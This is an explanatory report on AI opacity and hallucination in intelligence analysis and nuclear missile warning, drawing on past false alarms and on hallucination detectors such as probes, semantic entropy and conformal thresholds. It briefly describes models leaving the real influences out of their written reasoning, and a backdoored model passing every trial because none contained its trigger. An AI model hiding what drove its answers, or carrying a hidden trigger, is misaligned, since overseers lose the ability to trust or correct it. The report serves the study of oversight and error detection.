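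Some chains of thought do contribute to the answer, as DeepSeek-R1's letter-by-letter spelling of "DEEPSEEK" probably did. Researchers can measure the contribution by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with earlier Claude models and found that the effect varied considerably from task to task. A model probably needs its written steps more when adding up fuel deliveries from 12 reports than when choosing between "tank" and "casing".

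Even an incomplete chain of thought can expose a problem. If it includes the sentence "the user expects casings", a supervisor has a good reason to look again. The supervisor learns much less from the absence of such a sentence, because the tests above show that models often leave such influences out.

### Explaining a cargo label and a missile track

The analyst probably has hours or days to assess the *Marit Holm*, and the quickest way to learn what caused the model's label is to change the input and run the model again. If the label switches from "casings" to "tanks" when the analyst deletes the clerk's message, the message influenced the label. This test needs no access to the parameters and works even if every written explanation is unfaithful. It takes several runs, because a model that picks tokens by weighted chance may change its answer even when the input stays the same. It also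 doesn't explain how the message influenced the label.

The table compares the options. The times are estimates, except for the attribution graph.

| What someone examines | Who can do it | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons and sources | The analyst | Minutes | May leave out the real cause |
| Reruns with altered documents | The analyst, if the tool allows it | Minutes to an hour | Tests only the changes someone thinks of |
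| Jacobian lens | A specialist with the parameters and the input | Seconds to compute, longer to interpret | Gives words without their relationships |
| Attribution graph | A specialist with the parameters and the input | One to two hours, plus checks | Gave insight on about a quarter of prompts |

An officer who asks why a system labelled a radar track as a threat has far less time. If a conventional tracker produced the alert, an engineer can compare the position and speed it estimated with the measurements. But if a neural classifier assigned the label, its activations are as hard to read as a language model's. The studies described here dealt mainly with text, so they offer little guidance on features that represent radar returns.

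If a language model combined the track with written reports, the officer could read its stated reasons but would have little time to check them. An attribution graph can take an hour, while the Pentagon's request for space-threat software allows five seconds. Software could compute a list of words from the Jacobian lens much faster, but almost any list about missile warning would include "missile", whether or not the track was a missile.

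After the event, investigators could use the slower methods, provided the system had saved the sensor data, the retrieved reports and the exact version of the model. They might find that an old report about an exercise had helped produce the "threat" label, and engineers could then look for the same fault in other alerts. These findings would come too late to help the officers on duty decide how to respond to this alert.

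## Whether opacity makes errors hard to detect in early warning

In a nuclear crisis, a neural network could make a wrong judgement that operators have neither the time nor the information to challenge. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, calls this a key risk of using such networks. The worry depends on an argument with several steps:

- A wrong alert looks the same as a right one.
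- Nobody can find out in time, by examining the model, what caused the alert.
- Nobody can check the alert against the outside world in time.
- So operators can't tell wrong alerts from right ones.

If the argument holds, operators who trust the system will act on false alarms, and those who have stopped trusting it may dismiss a real attack. Harold Brown, the US Defense Secretary, feared that a real attack would be dismissed in June 1980, after three false alarms in two weeks. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), he assured President Carter that he would not let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored.

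### Testing the steps

How convincing a false alert looks depends on its cause. A language model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones, but false alerts from faulty hardware are often less convincing. On 28 May 1980, a failing component made one American command post's screen show 2,020 missiles for six seconds while another post's screen showed 9,000, and the officers took no action. A missed attack gives operators even less evidence of an error than a smooth false sentence does, because the screen looks the same as when there is no attack.

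The claim that nobody can find the cause of a model's error in time is mostly right. Tracing how a model produced a single word can take a specialist an hour or two. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that a Soviet land-based missile would have reached the United States in about 30 minutes, and that a submarine-launched one could have arrived sooner.

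The claim about the outside world is weaker, at least for missiles, because officers can check another sensor's data within minutes. Shorter-range defence may not leave time for that. Messmer notes that US Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop. Sensors also can't measure intentions. If a model reports that a missile regiment has dispersed to prepare a first strike, satellites may confirm the dispersal, but its purpose could stay unclear for weeks.

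The argument also assumes that operators have no other way to spot an error. In past false alarms, they did.

### How people caught four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, showed a mass Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Someone had accidentally fed a test scenario into the live computer. Brown explained the episode in a memo to President Carter. Odom forwarded that memo to the president's national security adviser in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

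Officers at NORAD could not tell at first that the attack was false. But other command posts received satellite and radar data that did not pass through NORAD's computer. Officers there noticed within a minute that the sensors were working normally and had detected nothing like the attack on the screen, and a conference of commanders ruled out an attack in under six minutes. Forden reports in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that officers were sceptical from the beginning because tensions with the Soviet Union were low.

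If a model had summarised only NORAD's display, it would have reported more than 200 missiles, and the summary would have matched its source. The reader would have needed the direct sensor data to find the error.

A failing chip caused the false alarms of May and June 1980 by inserting the digit 2 at random into messages that should have contained only zeros. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, saw two missiles on its screen and then 200, and ordered crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen began to show missiles too, and soon listed 220 that had supposedly already landed. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and the command posts were seeing different things.

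In this case the inconsistent readings were the evidence of a fault, and people use summaries to smooth out inconsistencies. A model that picked the latest figure and wrote "200 submarine-launched missiles detected" would have made an obvious fault look like a plausible attack. The models in the WARBENCH tests tended to do something similar when reports conflicted. But a model could also write that the screen shows 200 missiles, the sensors show none and the count was two a moment ago. Nobody seems to have published a test of which summary current models would produce.

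On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the alarm because he thought nobody would start a war with only five. According to Messmer, Petrov also knew that the system was new and relatively untested. A written summary would probably have included the number of missiles, but an alert that gave only "attack" and a confidence score would have omitted it. Petrov was also lucky that the number was low, since Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles if the sunlight had looked like hundreds.

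In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket looked to Russian radar technicians like an American submarine-launched missile, which could have blinded Russia's radars by exploding high in the atmosphere. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Forden is fairly confident that Yeltsin was reassured because Russia's satellites showed no launches from American missile fields, although this is an inference from the condition of the satellites at the time. A summary of that morning's data would have had to mention that the satellites detected no launches, which is easy to leave out because there is no event to report.

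In each of these cases, people could doubt the alarm without knowing why the system had gone wrong. They compared the alarm with other sensors, other screens or their own idea of how a war would begin. People could still make such comparisons with an opaque model, as long as they could see information other than its output.

Not knowing the cause did make the fault harder to repair. After 3 June 1980, engineers added a program to recognise the chip's error. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The new program failed to stop the false missiles from appearing again, and Strategic Air Command started its aircraft engines a second time.

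These four cases were all false alarms. There is no comparable record of how well people notice a real attack that their system has missed.

### Base rates and a second sensor

A second sensor is so useful because real attacks are rare. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless sensor readings or changes to the sensors. The command posts held another 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, and four at the next level of alarm. None of these conferences involved an actual attack.

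Suppose, with invented figures, that a sensor picks up 10,000 harmless events a year and that an attack comes once a century. The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless events. In an average year it produces ten false alarms and about 0.01 real ones, so

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{0.01 \times 0.99 + 10{,}000 \times 0.001} \approx 0.1\%$$

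An officer who assumed every alert was false would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but would dismiss the real attack.

Adding a second sensor with the same error rates can reduce false alerts if an alert counts only when both sensors raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, the second sensor repeats one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. That leaves about one false alert a century, roughly as many as there are real attacks, so an alert is right about half the time. The table shows how quickly this benefit disappears if the sensors tend to make the same mistakes.

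| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Double false alarms | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 1 a century | 50% |
| 1% | 10 a century | 9% |
| 10% | 1 a year | 1% |
| 50% | 5 a year | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 a year | 0.1% |

Two satellites of the same design might both mistake the same sunlit cloud for a rocket, but a radar would not, because it detects objects rather than heat or light. American designers therefore paired infrared satellites with radars, a principle that Hart and Goldwater call "dual phenomenology" and describe as critical to the system. In the example, requiring both sensors to agree lowers the share of attacks detected from 99 to 98 per cent, and officers lose minutes waiting for a missile to come within a radar's view.

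### One model for all the sensors

The sensors can lose their independence when software combines their data. Good software can do better than a rule requiring two alarms, since it can weigh a strong signal on one sensor against a weak one on the other. But any mistake the software makes reaches everyone who relies on the combined picture.

Suppose the combining software produces a false alert of its own for one harmless event in 100,000. That adds one false alert every ten years, ten times as many as the two sensors produce together, and lowers the chance that an alert is real from 50 to about 8 per cent. If the software made this mistake only once in a million events, the chance would still fall to 33 per cent.

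Much simpler computers failed far more often than that. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. In November 1979 and June 1980, the equipment that processed or passed on correct sensor data sent out false information. Officers found the errors because they also had sensor data that had not come through that equipment. After the second episode, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare the direct data with NORAD's, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

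The direct feeds could stay on if a combined engine like the one the Pentagon wants for space threats were installed. But if officers got used to watching only the combined picture, they would no longer make the comparison that exposed both errors.

Agencies can lose their independence without sharing sensors or computers. If three intelligence services ask the same model to interpret an ambiguous order to a missile brigade, their agreement may amount to a single opinion. The same applies within one country's command structure. Hart and Goldwater recommended that one part of the military judge whether an attack was under way and another manage the response. That arrangement gives people a second chance to catch a mistake, but they may miss it if both parts rely on the same model.

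Buying models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. For 349 models on a different set of questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

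Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.87 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. They also cite Goel and colleagues, who found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

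These percentages don't belong in the table above, because Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, whereas the table depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first is. Some of the agreement may also come from especially tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key, and multiple-choice questions have little in common with radar tracks. Still, the most accurate models had the most similar errors, and those are the models agencies will want to buy.

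Shared errors also make one model a poor check on another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's own counted as correct.

### Whether tested reliability is enough

Human analysts are opaque too. Petrov gave a reason for dismissing the alarm, but nobody could look inside his brain to check that it was his real reason. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that, in medicine, proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning,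 until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

London wants regulators to test each system doctors use on the specific task it will perform and limit it to that task. If it passes, he thinks it is wrong to choose a less accurate system just because people can understand it, because the extra mistakes would harm patients. The same reasoning applies to some work in a warning centre. If tests on thousands of recorded gas flares show that an opaque classifier mistakes fewer of them for rockets than one people can understand, refusing to use it would mean accepting avoidable false alarms.

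In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, so people don't usually have to choose between accuracy and understanding. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but three rules based on age and past crimes are equally accurate. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which revealed problems in the data.

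Rudin's argument is strongest for radar and infrared warning, where a missile track consists of meaningful measurements such as position and speed. It is weaker for intercepted messages, because no short list of rules can interpret free text as well as a language model.

She also points out that an opaque score is hard to combine with other information. Suppose a model gives an alert a 10 per cent chance of being real, and the officer on duty knows of a planned research launch that makes an attack five times less likely. The chance should fall to about 2 per cent if the model did not take the launch into account, but stay at 10 per cent if it did. An officer who cannot tell whether the model included the launch does not know which figure to use.

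Doctors and ethicists have not settled the dispute in medicine. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, want interpretability to carry as much weight as testing, partly because it may help people find biases. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every opaque tool. By that standard, a classifier that suggests where an officer should look would be more acceptable than one that triggers an automated response.

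London's position depends on testing a system for the task it will actually perform. For recognising a nuclear attack, nobody can do that properly.

### How much testing a warning system needs

The difficulty begins with false alarms, even though harmless events are plentiful. If a system's true false-alarm rate is $f$, it has a chance of $(1-f)^n$ of getting through $n$ independent harmless events without a false alarm. Suppose testers want 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. They need enough trials that a system with exactly that rate would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time:

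$$(1 - 0.0001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 30{,}000$$

The system must handle about 30,000 events without a false alarm. If it raises one, the testers need about 47,000 events to make the same claim. To show a rate below one in a million, roughly what the combining software in the earlier example would need, they would have to run about three million events without a failure.

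At 10,000 harmless events a year, collecting 30,000 takes three years. The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their release, and only about 820 harmless events would occur in that time. If a new model handled all of them correctly, testers could claim only that its false-alarm rate was below about one in 270.

Recordings make this much faster, since testers can run a new model on years of old data in about a day. But the calculation assumes independent events, and a thousand recordings of the same gas flare provide little more evidence than one. The recordings also have to include the unusual conditions that cause trouble. The Soviet satellites of 1983 had been operating only since the previous year, and Forden suggests that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields may never have lined up that way before. A test on the system's entire record could therefore have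 missed the problem.

Testing whether a system detects attacks is harder. It would have to detect 299 attacks in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its detection rate is above 99 per cent. Engineers can test whether a sensor detects a rocket because satellites have observed many real launches, including, according to Forden, every Iraqi Scud in the 1991 Gulf War. But the only examples of the start of a nuclear war are simulations, so engineers cannot test whether a model would recognise a real one. According to Messmer, data from nuclear crises are also scarce, so a model trained on other crises may misread the signals.

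If every attack in a warning model's training data came from a simulator, the model might learn to recognise the simulator rather than signs of an attack. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a similar failure in a program that seemed very good at finding pneumonia in chest X-rays until researchers tried it on images from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were high-risk. A warning model with this flaw would score well on further simulations but might miss a real attack.

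Simulations can also cause false alarms, as one did in November 1979. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* describes a test on 5 March 1980 at a radar site that was not yet in service. The system treated one simulated target as real, and NORAD called a conference within about a minute.

An adversary makes test results even less informative, because it can look for inputs the tests left out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that opacity can let tampering, such as data poisoning, spread unnoticed. A model with a backdoor could pass all 30,000 trials if none contained the trigger.

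Most of these difficulties also apply to people and to systems that engineers understand; no officer has faced 299 nuclear attacks, for example. But engineers know the physics behind a conventional tracker, so they can work out how it should behave when 200 missiles appear at once, even if they have only seen it follow one. They have much less basis for predicting how a large neural network would behave in untested conditions.

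### Whether AI could reduce false alarms

Some people who worry about AI in nuclear warning also expect it to help. Messmer writes that a model can recognise patterns faster and analyse data more thoroughly than a person, which could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. The Federation of American Scientists also expects AI to give decision-makers more time by processing large volumes of satellite, radar and intelligence data. Neither source reports a measured reduction in false alarms.

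Even a moderate improvement in each sensor could have a large effect. If AI cut the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, a single sensor would raise one false alarm a year instead of ten, although only about 1 per cent of its alerts would be real. If both sensors improved this much and their errors remained independent, about 99 per cent of double alerts would be real. But if the second sensor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only about 2 per cent would be. The errors would be more likely to stay independent if the satellites and the radars had separate classifiers, trained on different data by different teams, than if they shared one model.

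Language models could also reduce false alarms by finding written information that explains a sensor reading. Norway had announced its research rocket before the 1995 launch, but the notice reportedly never reached the Russian radar crews. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four missiles in a training exercise, and American commanders held a threat conference because one seemed to be on an unusual course. In both cases, a model that searched launch notices and intelligence reports might have found the harmless explanation within seconds. Officers could then have read the notice or report and judged whether it matched the track, without needing to know how the model found it.

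A model that finds harmless explanations for alarms can also find one for a real attack. Officers would find this error harder to notice than a false alarm, because the explanation gives them a reason to stop looking. An adversary who knew that the system discounted announced launches could disguise the first missile of an attack by announcing a research rocket.

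## Engineering measures against hallucination

A false explanation for an alarm does less harm if someone catches it before an officer relies on it. Engineers can detect hallucinations automatically by comparing a model's claims with its documents or by looking for signs that a claim is a guess. They can also make the model withhold claims that score badly on these checks. The design of the report affects whether a reader can find errors that the software missed.

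### Checking each claim against its source

Retrieval supplies a model with documents, but a reader also needs to know which document supports which claim. Developers therefore number the retrieved passages and instruct the model to cite one after each claim. A program then splits the draft into single claims and checks whether the cited passage supports each one, contradicts it or does not mention it. If the passage does not support a claim, the software can delete the claim, send it back to the model or flag it for the analyst.

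Comparing the summary with its source is necessary because a working link does not show that the source supports the summary. In Jean-Hugues Roy's test of seven chatbots, more than half of the articles that the links led to did not match the chatbot's summary. These chatbots were consumer assistants that searched the open web, and a tool restricted to a fixed set of documents should do better.

Ordinary software can prevent some citation failures. If the model writes only a passage number and a program inserts the link, the model can't invent one. If the model must also copy out the sentence it relies on, a program can search the document for those exact words, which requires no judgement about meaning. That search would have caught Perplexity's reworded quotation from a British union leader.

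Deciding whether a genuine passage supports a claim requires judgement, so a classifier or another language model has to do it. The result also depends on how the program splits sentences into claims. For example, it might split the sentence about the *Marit Holm*, "Posts report that army lorries collected the ship's cargo on Wednesday", into "army lorries were at the pier on Wednesday" and "the ship had cargo". Both claims would pass, because the error is in the word "collected". The check would find the error only if the program made "the lorries collected the cargo" a separate claim.

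A citation check also can't show whether a document is true, or whether the summary left out something important. It can be slow if the evidence is not already available. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) that a single sentence may contain tens of claims, each of which may need several web searches and model calls.

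### A second model as checker

Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to check names, dates, places and citations in text, so that they could label training data for another method. They tested this checker on paraphrased Wikipedia passages into which they had inserted 904 factual errors. It found 729 of the errors (80.6 per cent) and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the details that they had left unchanged.

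If a report contained 100 such details and five were wrong, at those rates the checker would find four of the errors and flag about 15 correct details. An analyst would look up about 19 details instead of 100, but one error would remain among the details the checker passed. A newer model would probably do better. Comparing a claim with a supplied document should also be easier than searching the web for evidence.

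The bigger limit is that two models may make the same mistake, as the comparison of wrong answers from 71 models suggested. If a model gets 1 per cent of its claims wrong, a checker that catches 80 per cent of errors, whatever their cause, cuts the error rate to 0.2 per cent. The chance that a 40-claim report contains an error then falls from 33 to about 8 per cent. If the checker instead shares half of the first model's misreadings and misses all of those errors, but still catches 80 per cent of the rest, the error rate falls only to 0.6 per cent, and about 21 per cent of reports still contain an error.

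Developers can make the check more independent by giving the second model only the claim and the cited passage, so that neither the analyst's leading question nor the rest of the draft can influence it. The second model may still associate "rocket-motor" with "casings" as strongly as the first did. A program that compares numbers, dates and names character by character has no such associations. Its mistakes come mainly from differences in abbreviation and spelling, so it complements a language model roughly as radar complements an infrared satellite.

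### Repeated sampling

If a model is guessing, its answer will often change when the question is repeated. Semantic entropy measures this variation across several answers to the same question, grouped by meaning. The grouping is necessary because "it docked on Tuesday" and "Tuesday was when it arrived" are the same answer in different words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the measure in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a hallucination detector in 2024.

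If a share $p_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose someone asks a model ten times what the cylinders on the *Marit Holm* are. Six answers mean rocket-motor casings, three mean brewing tanks and one means gas bottles. Then

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten answers with different meanings would give about 2.30 nats, while ten with the same meaning give zero, even if they are all wrong. A low value therefore shows that the model is consistent, but not that it is right.

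Two failures described earlier illustrate the difference. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday, an entropy of 1.10 nats, which is the maximum for three answers. When it counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so the entropy was at most 0.69 nats even though every answer was wrong. A model that has learned a false fact thoroughly, or that reads the same misleading document each time, may give the same wrong answer every time.

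Obeso and colleagues compared semantic entropy with other detectors using the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen invented detail a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, semantic entropy scored 0.81 on trivia questions but only 0.71 on long factual answers. Long answers are harder partly because they contain many claims, and ten drafts of a report will not all mention the same things.

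A simpler measure did slightly better on the trivia questions, with an AUC of 0.84. It used the model's next-token probabilities and needed only one answer. So the extra computing for repeated answers does not always give better results, but a customer can sample repeatedly without access to these probabilities.

Disagreement also needs careful handling when the evidence is ambiguous. The 6–3–1 split over the cylinders is useful because the documents don't settle what they are. Displaying the split would give the analyst a reason to ask for the cylinders' dimensions, but a tool that deleted every high-entropy claim would remove the question from the report.

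### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that detects signs of error in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while writing. To train one, engineers collect text the model has written, label which details are invented, and fit the classifier to predict those labels from the activations. They don't have to identify by hand features like those Lindsey and colleagues found in one model, which affect whether it answers or declines.

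In Obeso and colleagues' simplest version, the probe reads the list of activations $\mathbf{h}_i$ at token $i$, taken from a layer near the end of the network, and computes

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. A name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of "2002". The calculation adds almost no time, so the probe can flag a detail as the model writes it.

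The researchers trained their main probes on about 25,000 labelled answers from five open-weight models. They also trained a stronger version that uses a technique called LoRA to make small adjustments to the language model itself. The table shows the share of Llama-3.3-70B's errors that each method caught when allowed to flag 10 per cent of correct material.

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
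|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 26% | 55% | 40% |
| Simple probe | 65% | 65% | 86% | 69% |
| Probe with LoRA | 72% | 71% | 95% | 65% |

The training data included neither the medical nor the mathematical questions, so both sets tested whether the probes transferred to new subjects. The probes did about as well on medicine as on the long factual answers. Their success on mathematics was more surprising, because a wrong solution usually contains no invented name or date. They transferred less well from short answers to long ones. Probes trained only on trivia had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long text, so a vendor's results on quiz questions are a poor guide to performance on a ten-page assessment.

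Errors in the labels limit the precision of these results. The checker that produced the labels missed about a fifth of the planted errors and flagged 15.8 per cent of correct details, and the researchers used the same kind of labels to score the probes on long text. A probe that correctly passed a genuine name could be marked wrong because the checker had labelled the name as invented.

Even if the reported results are accurate, the best probe misses more than a quarter of invented details in long answers. In a report with 100 details, five of them invented, the probe would catch three or four of the invented ones and wrongly flag nine or ten genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for high-stakes use.

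An intelligence service cannot run a probe directly on a closed-weight model, but monitoring its text with a second model partly solves this problem. Researchers passed one model's text through a second model with its own probe, and the AUC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. A service could therefore run an open-weight model on its own network to monitor text from a closed one, though this would require extra computing. The method worked less well when the model that wrote the text was larger than the monitor, possibly because the smaller model had not learned some of the correct but obscure facts in the text.

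These probes are designed to detect false statements about the world, and they were not trained to find source errors. Rocket-motor casings exist, and the error is that this manifest doesn't list any. Obeso and colleagues also note that many errors involve a false relationship between real things, such as lorries and a cargo, with no invented name to flag. CH-Wang and colleagues (2024) have trained probes to find text that conflicts with a supplied document, which is closer to what an analyst needs.

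### Withholding doubtful claims

Any of these scores can trigger an abstention. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Their software stopped Llama-3.3-70B and substituted "I don't know" whenever a token's probe score exceeded a threshold. Without the threshold, the model attempted about 80 per cent of the questions and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. A stricter threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

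If the scores are well calibrated, the relative harm of each kind of mistake determines where to set the threshold. Scores often aren't well calibrated, but conformal prediction can be used to set a threshold without assuming that they are.

Suppose an intelligence service has 99 past reports in which analysts have marked every false claim. A detector has scored each claim, with higher scores for claims that look more reliable. For each report, engineers record the highest score among its false claims, or the lowest possible score if it has none. They sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. In each new report, the software deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

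A false claim survives only if the new report's highest-scoring false claim beats the threshold. If the new report is of the same kind as the old ones, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top ten places are above the threshold, so there is at most a 10 per cent chance that the shortened report contains a false claim. In general, with $n$ past reports and an acceptable failure rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the number in position

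$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A failure rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99 marked reports, and 0.1 per cent requires at least 999. The detector can be poor and the guarantee will still hold, but then the threshold will be high and few claims will survive. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied this approach to language models. They could guarantee that 80 to 90 per cent of outputs were correct while keeping most of the original text.

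The guarantee covers reports on average, so it can hold even when the most important reports often contain errors. Suppose 90 per cent of a service's reports concern routine shipping and the rest concern missiles. If 95 per cent of the shipping reports are free of errors, the overall rate will be 90 per cent even if only 45 per cent of the missile reports are. Engineers can set a separate threshold for missile reports if they have enough labelled examples. The guarantee also does not cover omissions, so an empty report satisfies it.

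The guarantee fails when new cases differ from the old ones, because the new report's number is then no longer equally likely to fall at every place in the ranking. A crisis might bring unfamiliar units, abbreviations and sources, and false claims about them could score higher than earlier false claims did. Replacing the model has a similar effect. The service would then need new marked reports, and for 99 reports of 40 claims each, analysts would have to check almost 4,000 claims.

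The software's output does not show whether the guarantee has lapsed, but engineers can keep checking a sample of new reports for a rise in failures. At a 10 per cent failure rate, they should expect about five failures in 50 reports, and would see ten or more by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. A service may not learn for years which claims were false about the world, but it can judge much sooner whether a claim was faithful to its documents. Conformal methods therefore suit source errors better than fact errors.

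Withholding claims also conflicts with US standards for intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets these in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which requires analysts to give every judgement that would be useful and not to avoid a difficult one to reduce the risk of being wrong. An analyst is supposed to say that the cylinders might be casings, how likely that is and why, but a tool tuned to avoid errors would tend to omit that judgement.

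### Designing the report

A flag on a draft helps only the people who see the draft, and the officers in the ship case apparently saw only the finished report. Some of the remedies are already US policy for human analysts. According to the Belfer Center (2024), ICD 203 grew out of legislation that followed the inquiries into 9/11 and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. A companion directive, ICD 206, covers sources.

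The first remedy is to link each claim to its original record. Under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), analysts must add a numbered reference whenever a judgement depends on a source. The reference should lead to the most original source available in a usable form, with enough detail for a reader to find it. For a claim about the *Marit Holm*'s cargo, that means the manifest, not a chatbot's summary of it. The source's relevance should also be clear to a reader who opens it. A reader who opens the manifest can then see if it lists "steel cylinders" where the report has "rocket-motor casings".

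Analysts must also keep a record of sources that may change or disappear, such as internet posts, usually for at least a year. An AI tool could do this automatically by saving each passage when the model reads it. Otherwise a reader may follow a link to a page that someone has since edited, and wrongly conclude that the model invented the claim.

The second remedy is to preserve words that express doubt. Under ICD 206, the description of an intelligence source's reliability must come from the source document, and an analyst who changes it substantially must indicate and explain the change. Software could apply the same idea to claims by looking for words such as "possibly" and "reportedly" in the cited passage and flagging any claim that omits them. A simple word search would flag some claims wrongly, but it would catch "The cylinders are for the Karsa works".

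ICD 203 is stricter about the wording of an analyst's own judgements. For example, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95. "Possibly" is not on the scale, so a model that changed the clerk's "possibly" to "likely" would add a probability the clerk never gave. It is safest to quote the clerk and state the analyst's estimate separately.

ODNI also distinguishes how likely an event is from how much confidence the evidence deserves, and doesn't allow analysts to combine the two in one sentence. A single machine-generated confidence score may mix them up. A score of 0.8 could mean that the cylinders are probably casings, or that the model probably read the manifest correctly. In its request for space-threat software, the Defense Innovation Unit asks for confidence scores, and how useful they are to an operator depends on which of the two they measure.

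Labeling AI drafting is a newer idea. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's label for fully automated products would not have covered the false ship report, because an analyst had handled it. A useful label would have to show what the AI did, such as translating a message, interpreting the cargo or only tidying the prose. If AI tidies the prose of nearly every report, a single label for all three tasks will soon be on nearly every report, and readers will stop noticing it.

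The US rules on AI are still incomplete. Federal News Network reports that an ODNI standard signed in December 2024, ICS 206-01, covers how analysts should cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems in work that uses open sources. Citing a chatbot discloses that AI was involved, but only the underlying record can support the claim. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, a directive on the agencies' use of AI, refers questions of analytic bias to ICD 203, which doesn't mention AI.

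Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reports that in March 2026 ODNI was still developing a policy framework and standards to speed up the agencies' use of AI. A US Senate bill introduced in May 2026 includes a section on clearly labelling AI outputs in targeting work. The section's heading doesn't mention other intelligence reports, so it may not have covered the report about the ship. The bill had not yet become law in August 2026, the date of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

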